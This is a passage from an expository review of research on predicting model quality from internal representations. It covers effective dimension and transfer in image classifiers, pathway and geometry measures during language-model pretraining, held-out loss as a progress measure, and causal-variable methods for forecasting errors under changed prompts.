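Most of the pairs are not independent, because they compare nearly the same two training methods. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a new recipe that its developers worked out on ResNet-50, raising that network's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9%. They then used it for several other networks, including ResNet-152. The recipe uses 600 passes through the data instead of 90. It also includes blending images, pasting patches of one image into another, averaging the weights over training, and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.

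In its documentation, PyTorch attributes the newer weights of the smallest RegNet in the table and the next larger one to a modified version of this recipe. According to release notes reproduced by PyUp, the refreshed models in general used the recipe and gained about three points on average. It was therefore probably used to train the newer weights in all 11 pairs that are not vision transformers.

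The eight RegNets are then closer to one experiment repeated on similar networks than to eight independent experiments. They reliably show that this change of recipe lowers effective dimension and harms transfer in RegNets, but they cannot show that the lower dimension causes the harm, or that the measure would work for a different change of recipe. For example, label smoothing might compress the classes while another part of the recipe harms transfer.

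The Wide ResNet is useful for separating the two explanations, although it provides only a single pair of weights. Its newer weights apparently come from the same recipe, yet they have a higher effective dimension than the older ones (10.59 against 9.19) and transfer better on eight of nine datasets. A measure that only detected the new recipe would have predicted this result incorrectly.

The vision transformer pairs instead compare a network before and after fine-tuning. According to PyTorch, the weights that Chou and colleagues treat as the older set combine a frozen network, pretrained on a collection called SWAG, with a linear classifier for ImageNet. *model_vit* (2025) reports that the largest transformer in the other set was also pretrained on SWAG, but the network was then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

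Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension in all three models, but the two largest transformers mostly transferred better afterwards. The geometric rule was right in only one of nine comparisons for one of them and four of nine for the other. In the largest, accuracy on wild species rose from 59.6% to 69.8%, so a drop in dimension can accompany useful learning.

### What a wrong choice costs

Counting correct predictions gives a difference of 0.03 points the same weight as one of 17 points. One can also calculate the average regret from the accuracies in the table.

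| Choice | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|
| Effective dimension and utility | 0.6 |
| Always the older weights | 0.8 |
| Random choice | 1.9 |
| Source accuracy | 3.1 |

Choosing a network by source accuracy is worse than choosing at random, and for some targets the loss in accuracy is large. On aircraft, the newer RegNet weights are on average 14.8 points less accurate than the older ones. A developer who froze the network with the higher ImageNet score would have lost more than a third of the accuracy on this task.

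That loss may not matter to someone who can train the whole network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the flower and car datasets, the older and newer versions reached similar accuracy, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first. Fine-tuning can presumably recover distinctions that a frozen representation no longer contains. The forecast is therefore mainly useful when the network is kept frozen or trained only a little further.

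The test on published weights gives no special support to the theory behind effective dimension and utility either. Chou and colleagues also tried NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and the average distance within classes, alone and in combinations of two. The results ranged from 62% to 76%, and some beat the original combination. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each measure can leave different pairs undecided. Still, many measures of the spread within classes seem to carry much the same information, and the simplest are easier to compute.

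### Corrupted images and familiar classes

Unlike in the tests on new classes, source accuracy was the strongest predictor when Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the same classes. These images came from CIFAR-10-C, with corruptions including fog, noise and altered contrast. Source accuracy did not always work, however, and the geometric measures showed different patterns for different corruptions. Nakai and colleagues' comparison on corrupted images also left it uncertain whether any internal measure beats source accuracy.

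This boundary makes sense because a network that classifies a blurred cat uses its original final layer, which does not need the information that distinguishes cat breeds. Discarding it does no harm in that case and may even remove some noise, but a probe for new classes may need that information.

New classes also differ in how new they are, and sorting the 126 comparisons by target suggests that this matters.

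| Target | *D* and Ψ right (of 14) | Source accuracy right (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 14 | 1 |
| Flowers | 13 | 1 |
| Cars | 12 | 3 |
| Wild species | 11 | 4 |
| Aircraft | 11 | 4 |
| Skin lesions | 11 | 2 |
| Textures | 9 | 6 |
| Scenes | 7 | 8 |
| Pets | 4 | 11 |

The pet classes are cat and dog breeds, and ImageNet already has more than 100 dog classes, so a network that is better at ImageNet should also be better at pets. It usually is, although the newer RegNet weights gain only 0.4 points on average. ImageNet has hardly any flower species, and the geometric rule is almost always right for flowers. The measures are computed from source images alone, so they give the same forecast for pets and flowers. Anyone using them has to judge separately how much the new classes resemble the old ones.

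Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) also used flowers as the unseen classes in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*. They fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured how well the representations of five flower species formed separate clusters. As training went on, accuracy on the 15 classes kept rising, but the separation of the flowers often levelled off and in most networks fell at least once.

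An earlier layer often separated the flowers better than the last one did. Chou and colleagues measure and probe only the penultimate layer, so their results may overstate how much information a compressed network has lost. That information could still be present a few layers earlier, where a probe could use it.

### Why low and high dimension can both be good signs

Better networks had a lower intrinsic dimension in the 260-model study but a higher effective dimension in Chou and colleagues' experiments, and these results need reconciling. A finding from Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, narrows down the explanation. Across 52 pretrained ImageNet models from 13 families, a higher effective dimension went with higher accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.75 after adjusting for other variables.

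| Study | Quantity | Networks compared | Accuracy on | Better networks have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260-model study | Intrinsic dimension of target images, from nearest neighbours | Many architectures | The same target images, with a probe | Lower values |
| Yadav | Effective dimension, without labels | 13 families | ImageNet | Higher values |
| Chou and colleagues | Effective dimension of each source class | One architecture at a time, similar source accuracy | New classes, with a probe | Higher values |

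The new classes cannot be the whole explanation, because Yadav found a positive relation without any new classes. Intrinsic dimension had a negative correlation on Flowers-102 in the 260-model study, while Chou and colleagues found that a higher effective dimension went with better transfer to flowers, and the target cannot explain this difference.

Part of the answer is that the studies measure different things under similar names. Within the 260-model study, accuracy rose weakly with RankMe, which describes the whole cloud of representations, and fell with intrinsic dimension, which describes only small neighbourhoods within it.

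The two studies also used different images. Chou and colleagues measured dimension within the source classes, while the 260-model study measured it around each target image. A network can have a high dimension in the first case and a low one in the second. In the example with flowers and cars, the second activation of network A has a variance of 6.5 across all the flowers but only 0.25 across the roses, so the old class is spread out and the new class is compact in the same useful representation.

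The usefulness of effective dimension also depends on which networks are compared. In Chou and colleagues' table, the older MobileNet has the highest effective dimension (13.07) and one of the fine-tuned transformers has the lowest (6.49). Yet the transformer gets 87.2% on cars and the MobileNet 53.3%. Ranking networks of different architectures by effective dimension would be a serious mistake, even where the measure works well within each architecture.

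Papers on neural collapse disagree in a similar way, and distinguishing source images from target images helps there too. As Chou and colleagues recount, Galanti, György and Hutter showed in 2022 that collapse can carry over to new classes if a network has trained on enough classes with many examples each. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that encouraging varied, uncorrelated features improves accuracy under distribution shift. A probe can easily separate new classes that each collapse to their own point, but it cannot separate new classes within a source class that has collapsed to one point, as with network B. Training on many fine-grained classes leaves fewer distinctions within each class for collapse to erase.

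This account does not explain why the newer RegNet weights transferred worse, even though ImageNet's 1,000 classes might seem like enough. It also does not explain why the correlation of NC1 changed sign when Chou and colleagues switched from SGD to AdamW. Measuring intrinsic dimension, effective dimension and collapse on the same networks, separately for source and target images, would test the explanation directly.

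## Following a language model's progress in pretraining from its internals

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers want to know whether pretraining is going well as it runs, but both of the usual ways to find out have drawbacks.

One way to follow pretraining is to run benchmark tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. But a model that has only learned to continue text doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers first have to tune a copy of each checkpoint to answer questions. Another way is to watch the training loss, which needs no extra computation. This loss is the cross-entropy, with the token that came next in the text as the correct class. If the model gives three correct tokens probabilities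 of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is the average of their negative logarithms, (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77. But the loss can level off while benchmark scores are still rising.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) proposes two internal measures to fill this gap. Grokking is generalisation that improves long after the training loss has flattened. Li, Fan and Zhou tested the measures on OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose pretraining checkpoints are public.

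### Flat loss, rising scores

To show that the gap exists, Li, Fan and Zhou sorted training texts by the step at which the model "memorised" them. A text counts as memorised once its loss drops below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value from then on. They sorted benchmark questions by the step after which the model answered them correctly almost every time, and paired groups of texts with groups of similar questions. In the four pairs they show for mathematics, accuracy jumps well after the loss levels off, and the delay is longer for texts memorised later.

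The sorting produces much of this picture. A text could enter a group only if its loss was flat after that group's step, and a question could enter only if accuracy on it jumped at that group's step, so the only finding is the delay between the two steps.

"Memorised" also overstates what the loss thresholds show. For chemistry, they ranged from 1.5 to 2.0, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 14%, for the correct token. OLMoE saw most texts only about once, so the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it, as Li, Fan and Zhou point out. Still, the general worry about loss is reasonable, because loss averages over every token, and few of those tokens relate to solving a particular kind of problem.

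### Routes through a mixture of experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process a given token. Most networks use all their units for every input, but OLMoE uses only some of its experts, so one can record an input's route through the model as a list of the experts selected in each layer.

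For each layer, Li, Fan and Zhou average the router's weights over all the tokens of a text and list the experts from the highest weight down until the total passes 0.7. If a layer gives 0.4 to expert 3, 0.25 to expert 1, 0.15 to expert 5 and less to every other expert, its list is 3, 1, 5. They join the lists from all the layers to form the text's pathway. Here are two invented texts in a model with two layers.

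| Text | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 5 | 9, 1 |
| B | 3, 5 | 9, 4 |

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one pathway into the other. Deleting expert 1 from the first layer of A and replacing expert 1 with expert 4 in the second layer gives B, so the distance is 2. The first measure is the average distance over pairs of texts. The idea is that a model that has learned general methods will process related texts along similar pathways.

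In OLMoE, the average distance starts low because nearly all texts take the same route at first. It rises as the model learns to treat texts differently, then falls again after the loss on those texts has settled. It falls most steeply in the early layers, but rises in the last layer.

The second measure, pathway consistency, follows a single text from layer to layer. Each router stores a vector for every expert. For each layer, one averages these vectors using the routing weights, then takes the cosine between the averages of neighbouring layers. The published formula is

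*C* = 1 − average of (cosine / largest cosine),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Cosines of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1, so *C* is 0.17.

A lower *C* means a smoother route under this formula, as Li, Fan and Zhou state when they define it. Yet they report a strong positive correlation between consistency and test accuracy, and read it as evidence that smooth routes go with generalisation. If the formula is used as written, this correlation means that the more accurate checkpoints had more erratic routes. They may have left out the subtraction from 1 when they calculated the correlations, but this isn't clear from the paper.

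A separate problem is that dividing by the largest cosine makes *C* measure how even a text's cosines are rather than how high. A text whose cosines are all 0.9 gets a *C* of 0, and so does one whose cosines are all 0.1, even though the second text's routes in neighbouring layers are nearly unrelated.

### How many checkpoints?

Li, Fan and Zhou took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, lightly tuned each one to follow instructions, and tested it in four subjects. These are the Pearson correlations with test accuracy. Validation loss is the loss on separate texts about the same subject.

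| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Loss should fall as accuracy rises, so its correlations with accuracy should be strongly negative. Most are weak, and half are positive. The pathway measures seem to track accuracy far better.

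However, the correlations leave out every checkpoint before accuracy began its sustained rise, and probably only a few remained, judging by the rank correlations. With ties, Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation between the ranks. Suppose four checkpoints have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a measure and 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4 on accuracy, because the middle two are tied. Then rho is 4.5/√(5 × 4.5) = 0.9487, exactly the size of the reported value for both pathway measures in mathematics and in chemistry. Five checkpoints in perfect order with one tie give 0.9747, the value for common sense, and six give 0.9856, the value for consistency in code.

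So the correlations probably rest on four to six checkpoints each. Five checkpoints with two tied pairs would also give 0.9487. For code, the rank correlations of the pathway measures are consistent with six checkpoints, but those of the losses are consistent only with five, so the two sets may not cover the same checkpoints. With four checkpoints and one tie, a random order would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.9487, positive or negative, one time in six.

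### Two series that both rise

A more basic problem would remain even with a hundred checkpoints. Test accuracy rises over the selected part of training, so any other quantity that moves steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with it. In the invented run below, a measure also rises.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 30 | 33 | 35 | 40 |
| Measure | 10 | 14 | 20 | 22 |
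| Change in accuracy | | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Change in measure | | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The measure has a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy, but the checkpoint number (1, 2, 3, 4) has a correlation of 0.98. These correlations therefore give a developer who knows how long training has been running no reason to use the measure.

Comparing the changes between checkpoints removes the shared trend. In the example, accuracy grows most when the measure grows least, and the correlation between the changes is −0.98. If the measure followed progress, this correlation would have the same sign as the correlation between the original values. A partial correlation that adjusts for the training step is another option, but neither method is very informative with only three to five changes, so the test would need many more checkpoints than Li, Fan and Zhou used.

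An even better test would be to train several models with different data or learning rates and compare them at the same step. This would hold training time constant and match the problem developers face of telling which runs are going well and which are going wrong.

One of the control experiments counts against the idea that pathways converge for all texts during training. When Li, Fan and Zhou compared mathematics texts with code, the distance between pathways rose and fell without a steady decline. Pathways converged only among related texts, as one would expect if the model were learning methods for each subject. This makes the fall in distance more interesting as a description of training, but it doesn't show that the fall predicts accuracy.

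They also prove a bound on the test error of a one-layer mixture of experts, and the bound is lower when routing is simpler. The proof assumes that the router never changes, but it is meant to explain the finding that OLMoE's routes keep changing.

Pathway distance starts low, rises, and then falls again during training, so a low value could mean either an untrained model or a good one. Li, Fan and Zhou worked out which part of the curve a model was on by looking at when its benchmark accuracy began to rise, but the measure was meant to spare developers those benchmark tests. The measure also works only for mixture-of-experts models, and they leave an equivalent for ordinary networks to future work.

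### Expansion and compression

A measure that rises and then falls cannot owe its results to a simple shared trend, and two of the label-free scores from the image-model comparison behave this way in language models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed RankMe and α-ReQ through the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with public checkpoints. They fed each checkpoint passages of web text and took the final layer's representation of the last token. (They compute RankMe from the eigenvalues rather than their square roots. The eigenvalues 144, 36, 16 and 9 then give 2.43 instead of 3.46, so the numbers are not comparable with those for image models.)

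The loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

- While the learning rate was still increasing, the representations collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text.
- They then expanded, with RankMe growing two- to threefold.
- Finally the variance became concentrated in the leading directions again, so RankMe fell and α rose.

The phases appeared in models of very different sizes and in the intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which had the longest run, then went through further expansion and compression.

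Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared the models' predictions with simple counts from the training data to find out what the models were learning in each phase. For each token, they found the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counted what came next there. Pythia's agreement with these counts grew during the expansion and peaked near its end, so in that phase the models were largely learning which short phrases are common.

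On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact without seeing any options, accuracy improved mostly during compression, as RankMe fell. On SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, accuracy improved during both expansion and compression, so the same RankMe value could belong to a weaker model during expansion or a better one during compression. Judging progress from RankMe therefore requires knowing the phase.

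The evidence linking phases to abilities is also weaker than it looks from the number of models. The Pythia models all saw the same data in the same order, so a turning point they share is closer to one observation than to five.

Another experiment by Li, Agrawal and colleagues makes it doubtful that the leading directions themselves hold the information the models need. The researchers removed the ten directions with the most variance from the representations and measured accuracy on SciQ again. They also tried keeping only the leading directions.

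| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the top ten directions made hardly any difference, and the top 50 alone were nearly useless. But RankMe gives more weight to directions with larger eigenvalues, so the score is most sensitive to directions that these answers barely depend on. It may still change at the same time as accuracy, but it doesn't measure the information that produces the answers.

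### Profiles of finished models

A related proposal, *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), measures finished models rather than checkpoints. It computes three numbers for each of eight open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, by running them on 100 unlabelled prompts. The first two, the participation ratio and an effective rank based on entropy, like RankMe, describe how spread out the representations are. The third, the "entropy floor", is the lowest average entropy the model reaches as the prompts get longer, where entropy here measures how uncertain its next-token prediction is.

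All nine correlations between these numbers and scores on three benchmarks were negative, so models with more compact representations and more confident predictions tended to score higher. But the correlations ranged from about −0.32 to −0.75, and with eight models only one was significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the nine tests.

Model size is a confounder here, just as time is during training. The entropy floor had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and larger models also tend to do better on benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the floor's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.80. After Chakraborty and colleagues adjusted for size, the correlation shrank to −0.29 and was no longer significant.

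They present the profile as a complement to benchmarks, not a replacement, and emphasise that models with similar scores can have very different profiles. For example, Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B do about equally well on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but Qwen's representations are much more compact. This could mean that the benchmark misses a difference between the models, or that compactness has little to do with reasoning.

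Chakraborty and colleagues designed two tests to show that the profile matters. One measures how accurately models resolve ambiguous sentences, and accuracy tended to be higher when the entropy floor was lower (a correlation of −0.79). But the correlation depends on how the floor is measured, ranging from −0.44 to −0.87 with other sets of prompt lengths. The test also has only 20 different items, each repeated five times.

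### Loss on unseen text

Language models have a simple test that image classifiers lack, which is to compute their loss on text they have not trained on. This is an extrinsic evaluation, but it needs no human labelling because the next token in the text is the label. Held-out loss is therefore the baseline for internal measures of language models, as source accuracy is for image classifiers.

Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) made the comparison directly in *Beyond Perplexity*. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rank models identically.) They trained small language models of three sizes, with 60 to 350 million parameters, using ordinary training and five memory-saving methods. They took five checkpoints from each of the 18 runs, 90 in all, and fitted a linear formula to predict a checkpoint's average score on 11 benchmark tasks, leaving out one model size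 or one training method at a time. The geometric measures include sharpness, the spread of the weight matrices' singular values, and how far activations differ from those of ordinary training.

| Predictors | Correlation, new size | Correlation, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight geometric measures | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

Held-out loss alone tracked scores far better than eight internal measures together. The shared trend inflates the correlations for loss too, since loss falls and scores rise with both training and model size, but the internal measures had the same advantage.

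Adding the eight measures to the loss in the formula improved its predictions a little. This gain may be overstated, because Shivagunde and colleagues chose the measures from a longer list by checking which ones had a consistent relation to the benchmark scores at all three model sizes. They then used the formula to predict those same scores.

Loss was less reliable for choosing between similar models. The Fira method had the lowest loss at every model size, but another method, CoLA, did best on several groups of tasks at the two larger sizes. There was only one run per method, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But as Shivagunde and colleagues recount, Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that two language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks, and that flatness predicts which does better. Internal measures are most useful when loss cannot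 distinguish between models.

This also helps explain why loss looked like such a poor guide for OLMoE. Li, Fan and Zhou examined a handful of points from a single run, over a stretch where the loss had nearly stopped moving, and a quantity that barely varies will not correlate well with others. Across runs that differ in size and method, the loss varies much more and is a good guide.

### Held-out loss at the largest developers

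In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should adopt this test as a common measure of progress. The post reports the held-out loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any later training stage. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

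METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the loss of 13 models on the same held-out text, taken from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

It is less clear how much this reveals about a model's abilities. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) observes that the loss still tracks perceived performance strikingly well, but stresses that it measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. The progress between them came almost entirely from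 later training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI's models would have seemed to have stopped improving.

Don't Worry About the Vase also warns about comparing models from different developers, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 100-character passage, so each has a total loss of 20. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks better even though both predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.2 for both, but the developers would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

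Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

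Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much improvement in capabilities held-out loss misses. Among open reasoning models built on base models with equal held-out loss, scores on a general capabilities index still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or web text. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' closed models.

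Internal measures of a base model miss these gains for the same reason. Measures of the finished model could in principle detect them, but the direction of change would be hard to interpret. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers expanded the model's representations, which improved accuracy on data like the examples but made the model less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers compressed the representations, and the models got more reward but gave less varied answers.

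## Predicting a language model's errors under changed prompts from its mechanisms

All the measures so far give one number for a whole network, but someone using a language model often wants to know whether the answer it has just given is right. Huang and colleagues predict whether individual answers are right, including answers to prompts unlike those they used to fit their predictor. They look for an internal variable that causes the model's answers, and check whether it still does so when the prompt changes.

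They argue that a model can answer reliably only if it computes certain intermediate results, so a wrong answer to an unusual prompt should show up in one of them. Other features may accompany right answers on source prompts by coincidence, and can stop doing so when the prompts change.

### Swapping one internal value

In one task, the model has to output the name that occurs only once in a text such as "Mary and John were working at the shop. John decided to give a ring to". The right answer is Mary. Earlier research suggests that language models work out whether the right name came first or second, then copy the name in that position. If so, position would be an internal variable with two possible values. Researchers can test this by copying part of the activations from one prompt, the donor, into the model while it processes another, the recipient.

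| Run | Names | Repeated name | Position of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Mary, John | John | First | Mary |
| Donor | Alice, Bob | Alice | Second | Bob |
| Recipient with the donor's position | Mary, John | John | Second | John |

The model would output Bob if the copied part carried the donor's answer, and Mary if the copied part had no effect. John is not the answer to either prompt, so getting John is good evidence that the copied part carries the position and that the model's answer depends on it.

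A single activation rarely encodes a whole variable, so Huang and colleagues use distributed alignment search to find the directions that encode it. Suppose a representation has two activations and their average encodes the position. The recipient has activations (4, 0), with an average of 2, and the donor has (1, 5), with an average of 3. Replacing the recipient's average with the donor's while keeping the recipient's difference gives (5, 1). In the real model, the method uses gradient descent to find the directions whose replacement most often produces the expected answer. The share of swaps that produce it is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

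### Four methods of forecasting

Huang and colleagues compare four methods:

- Confidence scores average the logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to its own output tokens.
- Correctness probing trains a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones.
- Counterfactual simulation copies the causal variable from the new prompt into several prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model's answer to the new prompt implies the position "second", every recipient should now output its second name. The more often this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be right.
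- Value probing trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast.

All of the methods use labels for the source prompts, if only to choose settings such as the layer, but none uses labels for the changed prompts. Most tasks had 2,048 training prompts and 1,024 validation prompts, half of them with right answers. Correctness probing learns from both right and wrong answers, while the two causal methods need only right ones.

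The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1.

### Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks. Besides the name task, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two bounds, name the country a city is in, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It also has to follow an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from.

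For each task, Huang and colleagues chose two prompt changes that lowered accuracy. The table shows seven of the ten changes. The confidence column gives the best of four variants, which overstates how well confidence would work in practice, because nobody would know in advance which variant was best.

| Prompts | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Simulation |
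|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, source | 98 | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names in Chinese | 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices, source | 96 | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Other currency symbol | 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities, source | 90 | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| Prompt in Japanese | 86 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
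| Examples from Suriname | 72 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, source | 65 | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Distracting extra option | 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, source | 97 | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Longer passages | 96 | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Rephrased question | 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

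(For the prompts with examples from Suriname, the paper gives an accuracy of 78% in one table and 72% in another.)

On source prompts, an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt often does as well as simulation. But simulation was best for eight of the ten prompt changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The last-token probe was much less stable. When they rephrased the name task as a question about a story, its AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing.

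Comparing the two probe columns is a cleaner test of whether causal variables are better features, because they use the same method on different representations, whereas simulation and the probe also differ in method. For MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable is itself at the last token, so the two columns hardly differ. Across the six prompt changes to the other three tasks, the average AUROC is 0.81 for the causal variable and 0.70 for the last token. This is good evidence that the causal location matters, though it comes from only three tasks and one model.

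Simulation's advantage over confidence depends on how much the prompt change harms the model. For the city task, Huang and colleagues varied the country of the example cities in the prompt. With Vietnamese examples, accuracy hardly fell, and the best confidence score predicted errors about as well as simulation did (0.933 against 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the figure for confidence dropped to 0.739, while the figure for simulation stayed at 0.931.

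Even a forecast with a high AUROC raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model is right 91% of the time and a forecast flags 75% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Among 1,000 answers, the forecast flags about 68 wrong ones and 182 right ones, so nearly three quarters of the alarms are false.

### When researchers know only part of the mechanism

The method works best on tasks where correct answers are easy to compute, which is where it is least needed. For the tasks involving names and prices, the known mechanism is also a procedure for finding the right answer, so a few lines of code could mark the model's outputs without anyone having to predict its errors.

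MMLU is closer to a realistic case. Its questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and researchers do not know how the model answers them, except for part of the last step, in which it selects one of the listed options. A model can do this step correctly even after getting the algebra wrong, and the causal variable would then look normal. Simulation was therefore slightly worse than confidence on source questions (0.785 against 0.810).

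Simulation did better than confidence when Huang and colleagues added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A", but its lead was only 0.04, compared with 0.23 for Chinese names. The added option probably interferes with the selection step, the part of the mechanism that simulation checks.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested the causal methods on code. Two open models wrote programs and then judged, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each was correct. The task was to forecast whether this verdict was right. Campos and colleagues fitted the forecasts on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another.

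| Model and test | Confidence | Probe | Value probing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, other language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b, same language | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.713 | 0.808 |
| gpt-oss-20b, other language | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. Moving from competition problems to practical programming tasks was harder still, and every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.453 and 0.485 on those tasks, while confidence scored 0.552. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

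The methods in the table owe much of their success to recognising problems on which the model judges poorly. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder fell to about 0.62 in a new language. So pooling problems of different difficulty raises the score, much as pooling networks of different depth can raise a correlation.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a task for which no mechanism is known. Entrants get a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still answer correctly when the problem changes. In the organisers' first tests on one model, a linear probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69% (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Given these margins, it is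 uncertain which method is more accurate.

### Attention patterns and the choice between two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predict which rule a whole model follows. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string with equally many opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

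| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Source |
| `()))` | Reject | Reject | Source |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Target |

All the models reached at least 99% source accuracy, so source accuracy cannot show which rule a model has learned. On target strings, some models followed the counting rule perfectly and others came close to following the nesting rule. Another 18 models based their answers only on the first symbol of each target string. Doing the same on source strings would have lowered their accuracy.

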